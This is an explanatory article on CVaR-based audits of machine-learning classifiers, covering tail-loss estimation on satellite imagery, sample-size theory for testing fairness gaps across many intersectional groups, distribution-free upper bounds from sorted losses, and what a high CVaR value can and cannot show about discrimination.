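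Linear regression did about as well as ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost at every subgroup size, which supports choosing the simplest model. But all four did badly on the tail, with losses up to six times the average at α = 0.05. Comparing average losses would not have revealed this.

In the second case study, models sorted satellite images into 62 types of land use. Li, Namkoong and Xia audited four models on images from 2002–13, then checked their performance on images from 2016–18. One model was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The table shows accuracy and mean cross-entropy.

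| Model | 2002–13 | 2016–18 | 2016–18, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% / 2.78 | 56% / 2.84 | 38% / 3.08 |
| DenseNet, average loss | 61% / 2.78 | 53% / 3.50 | 33% / 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant risk | 59% / 2.44 | 51% / 2.94 | 31% / 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% / 2.75 | 53% / 3.55 | 31% / 5.61 |

On the earlier images, the invariant-risk model had the lowest average loss, but the CLIP-based model had by far the lowest covariate-level CVaR. The CLIP-based model was also the most accurate on the later images, both overall and in Africa. In two further comparisons at α = 0.1, its CVaR was 3.47 against 5.05 for ResNet-18, and 3.54 against 6.07 for VGG-11. Its accuracy on the later images was five points higher than ResNet-18's and three points higher than VGG-11's.

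This is weaker evidence for the audit than it seems. The CLIP-based model originally had an average loss of 1.6, so comparing average losses would have selected it too. To test whether CVaR could still identify it, the researchers adjusted its confidence until its average loss matched that of the worst other model. Its accuracy is much lower in Africa than on the earlier images, but its loss is only slightly higher, which suggests that the adjustment made its predictions less confident. Lower confidence raises the average loss but prevents very high losses, so it would lower CVaR relative to the average even if the model were no more robust.

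The estimates also depended on the features available for defining subgroups. They were much higher when these included the true type of land use as well as place, time and cloud cover, because some types are much harder to recognise. The loss model underestimated the highest losses, particularly for the DenseNet model trained on average loss. In this comparison, the error made the CLIP-based model's competitors look better, but in an audit of a single classifier it could hide the problem the auditor is looking for.

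### Testing the gaps between many groups

Many audits define groups by combining named attributes such as race, sex and age. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since 20 yes-or-no attributes define over a million groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that most such groups have few members in the data, and that fairness metrics, usually reported as single numbers, are noisy estimates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point at which the uncertainty about a group's disparity exceeds the disparity itself. Beyond that point, a real gap in a small group can go undetected.

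Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, average the largest gaps instead of looking for the single largest one. A group's gap is the absolute difference between its rate and the average rate over all groups. The rate can be an error rate, such as the false positive rate, or the share of people who receive the favourable decision. With the second choice, the audit can provide direct evidence of disparate impact, which an audit of losses cannot. The auditor gives each group a weight, and CVaR at level α is the average gap over the worst fraction α of the total weight. With 1,000 equally weighted groups and α = 0.1, it is the mean of the 100 largest gaps.

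Their test does not estimate this CVaR. It only distinguishes between two possibilities, that CVaR is zero or that it is at least some value ε. To do so, it estimates the variance of the rates across groups, which satisfies

variance ≥ α × CVaR².

If CVaR is at least ε, the variance is at least αε². The test therefore reports a disparity when the estimated variance is at least αε²/2.

Estimating this variance requires pairs of people from the same group, but not a reliable rate for every group. In a random sample of 10,000 people from about a million equally large groups, most people are the only member of their group in the sample, but there are nearly 50 pairs from the same group. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the required sample size grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

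For G equally weighted groups, leaving out constants, the largest gap requires about G/ε² people. The CVaR test on a random sample needs at most

√G / (αε²) + 1 / (α²ε⁴).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also propose choosing groups at random and recruiting two people from each, which removes the first term. The table shows the results for ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Largest gap | CVaR, random sample | CVaR, two people per chosen group |
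|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 million | 1.0 million | – |
| 20 | 105 million | 2.0 million | 1 million |
| 30 | 107 billion | 34 million | 1 million |

Choosing groups requires that no group has much weight, so it can't be used in the first row, where an auditor would do better to measure every gap. In the other rows it needs far fewer samples, but the number can still be very large, even though it doesn't depend on the number of groups.

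Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculate how many attributes an auditor could handle with 50,000 people and ε = 0.1. They require only that the test is wrong at most 45% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. With 18 attributes, no test for the largest gap can meet this requirement. For CVaR at α = 0.1, they put the limit at 25 attributes, although their printed formula gives nearly 30. They conclude that a reliable test with 25 attributes is possible, but their calculation doesn't show this, because it only proves that tests fail above the limit.

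In simulations with 1,024 groups, the CVaR test needed far fewer people than the theory suggests. One fifth of the groups received the favourable decision 5% of the time and the rest 50% of the time. When groups had equal weights, recruiting two people from each chosen group gave almost perfect results with a sample of 100. Real disparities may be harder to detect than these, which were large and widespread.

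The test achieves these savings at the risk of missing a single small group. Suppose one of 1,000 equally weighted groups has a rate 40 points below all the others. The largest gap is about 0.40, but CVaR at α = 0.1 averages it with 99 tiny gaps and comes to about 0.004. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overlook gaps in very rare groups. They expect this to be uncommon in practice but have not tested it on real data.

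The test also gives no guarantee when CVaR lies between zero and ε. Few real classifiers will have exactly equal rates across thousands of groups, so many will fall in this range. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a different measure for combined groups, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, which is also meant to reduce the amount of data needed.

### Upper bounds from sorted losses

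An estimate of CVaR can be too low by chance, which matters if a regulator wants assurance that tail losses do not exceed a set limit. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) calculate upper bounds on CVaR that hold with a chosen probability for any distribution of losses, provided the cases are independent draws from the population.

The auditor sorts the losses of n new cases. If losses are continuously distributed, the share of the population with losses below the i-th smallest observed loss follows a known probability distribution that depends only on i and n. The auditor uses this distribution to set a lower limit on each share, so that all the limits hold together with 95% probability, and then calculates the CVaR of the worst loss distribution these limits allow.

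The main difficulty is that some people may have losses above the highest one in the sample. With 500 cases, they could make up as much as 0.6% of the population at 95% confidence, even when this limit is considered alone. The bound has to assign them the highest possible loss. That 0.6% of the population is about 6% of the tail at α = 0.1, but about 60% at α = 0.01.

Snell and colleagues reduce the resulting caution by dropping the limits on low losses, which do not affect the tail. They tested this on MS-COCO, where a model has to identify which of 80 types of object are present in a photograph. They used 500 photographs to calculate the bounds and choose among 500 thresholds for reporting an object. At α = 0.1, the guaranteed CVaR was 0.419, while the actual CVaR on other photographs was 0.207. With every limit kept, the guarantee was 0.453. Two standard methods gave 0.97 and 1.0, which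 are practically useless because no loss can exceed 1.

The guarantee was thus about twice the actual CVaR, whereas the best guarantee for the mean loss was 0.055, close to the actual 0.048. None of the CVaR guarantees failed in 1,000 trials, although a 95% guarantee allows about 50 failures. An auditor can trust such a bound as an upper limit, but it is too loose to use as an estimate of the CVaR.

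The bounds can also be used to choose the threshold after training. On CIFAR-100, choosing the threshold by its CVaR bound instead of its mean bound lowered the guaranteed CVaR from 0.664 to 0.627 but raised the guaranteed mean loss from 0.156 to 0.353.

### The nursery-school test

Snell and colleagues also applied their method to two named groups in the Nursery dataset of nursery school applications, families whose finances were "convenient" and families whose finances were "inconvenient". They trained a logistic regression on 8,683 applications to predict each applicant's rank on a five-point scale from "not recommended" to "special priority", then separated the test cases by group. The loss penalised missing the correct rank more heavily for higher-ranked applicants. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 applications from each group to bound that group's CVaR at α = 0.1.

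Their method gave the best result for both groups, according to a chart without exact figures. They cite Williamson and Menon, who use CVaR as a fairness measure by applying it to group means, but they apply it to individual losses within each group. The bound therefore also covers unrecorded subgroups that make up at least 10% of the "inconvenient" applicants.

The experiment compares ways of calculating bounds and does not test whether anything reduces disparities. Two upper bounds also do not determine how far apart the groups are. If the bounds are 0.50 and 0.40, the actual values could still be equal or in the reverse order. To show that one group is worse off, an auditor would need a lower bound for that group that exceeds the upper bound for the other.

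### What each audit can detect

| | Covariate-level estimate | Test of group gaps | Bound from sorted losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over | Expected losses given features | Differences from the average rate | Individual losses |
| Group labels | Optional | Required | Needed only for separate results |
| Result | Estimate and confidence interval | Disparity or no disparity | Upper bound |
| May overlook | Subgroups the loss model fails to find | Groups with little weight | Subgroups smaller than α |

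Under zero-one loss, individual-level CVaR depends only on the error rate, so a bound from sorted losses gives no more information than a bound on that rate. Covariate-level CVaR avoids this problem because expected error rates can differ between subgroups, but Li, Namkoong and Xia leave a thorough study of that case to future work.

Figures from different papers may also be hard to compare. Mansouri uses "Loss-CVaR" for an average over the worst group means when evaluating classifiers, and for an average over the worst 10% of individual losses when training them.

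### Why a high value does not show discrimination

None of these figures identifies a protected group. The people in the tail may share only a trait unrelated to discrimination law, such as the hard-to-predict incomes in Martinez and colleagues' census data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' test measures gaps as absolute differences, so the tail can also contain groups that are treated unusually well.

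The flawless lender from the earlier example, which approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, shows how the audits can disagree. An audit of its zero-one losses would find no disparity because every loss is zero. If the two groups have equal weight, the average approval rate is 45%, each group's rate is 15 points from that average, and the CVaR of these gaps is 0.15 at every α. That figure shows that the approval rates are unequal, but not which group has the lower rate, whether the repayment records are fair, or whether the lender could justify its decisions in court.

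An auditor has to test groups individually to find out which ones have a problem. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) resamples the audit data to calculate confidence bounds for many named subpopulations at once. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags particular subgroups and warns that some flags will arise by chance. An auditor who tested 1,024 groups separately at the 5% level would flag about 51 even if the classifier treated them all alike. Correcting for this reduces false alarms but makes real disparities in small groups harder to detect.

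An auditor without a list of groups can try to describe the tail instead. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* first finds the patients for whom a medical model performs worst, then searches for combinations of up to three features that describe them. It found 13 subgroups with significantly worse performance, none larger than 4.4% of the evaluation data. The model performed worst on patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81. Other subgroups had sepsis with anaemia or with acute respiratory failure. Doctors can use these descriptions to see when to be careful with the model's predictions. Checking whether the same conditions are more common in a protected group requires data on group membership.
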